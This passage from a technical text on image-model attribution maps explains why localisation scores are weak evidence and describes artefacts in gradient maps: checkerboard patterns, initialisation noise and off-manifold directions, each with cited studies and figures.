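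For an image-to-image version, one could train a denoiser to draw a dark disc in the bottom-right corner whenever a small marker appears in the top-left. The correct map for the disc has to include the marker. The marker is neither copied into the disc nor close to it, so a map that relies on copying or closeness would miss it. Erasing the marker shows directly how much of the disc depends on it. Mahajan and colleagues ran a similar experiment by training a diffusion model on watermarked faces, but they knew only which part of the output was memorised, not which input cells should be responsible.

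### Why finding the right place is weak evidence

Many studies only check whether a map marks the object, lesion or defect that a person would point to. This is easy to measure, but a scratch has sharp edges, and an area masked for inpainting may be a flat patch with a hard border, so any map that responds to edges or contrast will find them, whether or not the model used them. The brain-scan study discussed earlier suggests that this happens in practice, since its anomaly maps looked much the same without their gradient weights.

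Poolpol and colleagues found that every class-specific method marked the lesion in a breast scan of one malignant tumour, but the methods' deletion scores with blocked attention ranged from 0.336 to at least 0.417 across the test set. Maps that look similar can therefore differ in how well they identify what the network relies on.

Localisation scores can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the network. When Rao and colleagues blurred the maps from integrated gradients, the maps located photographs in a grid better than Grad-CAM did, although blurring adds no information about the network. Blurring slightly worsened the results in DiFull because attribution leaked across the borders between photographs. Grad-CAM also usually has an easier task, since it explains only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same part, the two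 methods did about equally well.

A correct map can also get a low score if the score rewards attribution inside the mask. For example, if an inpainting model copies a brick pattern from the other end of a wall, the correct map lies mostly outside the mask.

Tests that change the network or its input give better evidence than localisation scores, because they measure whether the marked cells affect the output. Someone who has only localisation scores can at least also compute them for an edge detector and for the same network with random weights. If these baselines score nearly as well, the original score is weak evidence about the trained model.

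### Artefacts in gradient maps

Even correctly computed gradients can contain patterns that have little to do with the image. One is a checkerboard, which comes from convolutions with stride 2. Encoders often use these to shrink the grid. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, illustrate the problem with the filter

$$k = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

With a stride of 2, each input cell is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 for three cells in every block of four and −1 for the fourth, regardless of the image.

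Herdt and colleagues studied maps computed at hidden layers, where the pattern can hide everything else. They replaced each such convolution after the first with a smoother way of shrinking the grid and trained the replacements to reproduce the original outputs. This reduced the total variation of gradient maps, the sum of differences between neighbouring cells, by 31.5% on average and by as much as 58.0% in a U-Net that segments tissue scans. With these replacements, one classifier's accuracy fell only from 73.29% to 73.12%. A simpler fix, averaging over four shifted copies of the input, needed no training but reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 53.25%.

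The checkerboard is accurate, because raising one of the −1 cells lowers the sum. Removing it requires changing the network, so the new map explains a slightly different network. Adding up the gradient within each block of four cells takes less work and leaves the network unchanged, but it lowers the map's resolution. In the example, every block sums to 2.

Random starting weights also leave traces. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a classifier that differed only in their random choices, and compared the maps for the same image. They divided the size of the average map $\mu$ by the size of the variation $\sigma$ around it:

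$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

For gradient maps, this signal-to-noise ratio was 0.44 to 0.59, depending on the network and dataset, so the variation was about twice as large as the common pattern. Integrated gradients reached 0.58 to 0.74. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and only for some networks. Averaging the maps of 30 networks multiplies the ratio by about 5.5, and averaging 50 multiplies it by about 7.

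Whether to average maps across networks depends on the question. Two networks may use different pixels, in which case both maps are right. An average helps in learning about the data, such as which tissue predicts a disease, but it can hide a fault in the network that a hospital uses. The low correlations that Crabbé and van der Schaar found between encoders trained on different tasks may be partly due to the same randomness.

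Finally, a gradient can point towards images that do not exist. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and most small changes to a photograph just add noise. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used a VAE to measure this. They generated handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels from 10 latent variables, so at each image the decoder's derivatives give the 10 directions in which the image can change and still look like a digit. They then calculated what fraction of a gradient map's length lies in those directions:

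| Map | Fraction |
|---|---|
| Random noise | about 0.1 |
| Gradient, ordinary classifier | 0.31 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.40 |
| Gradient, classifier trained to resist adversarial changes | 0.68 |

One remedy is to keep only the realistic part of the map. People overwhelmingly found this part easier to relate to the image than the rest, but that does not make it more faithful. If the two left cells of the four-cell model are always equal in realistic images, a model that averages them and a model that copies only the first cell return the same output for every realistic image. Their gradient maps for $y_1$ are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Keeping only the realistic part turns both into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which hides that the copying model never reads the second cell.
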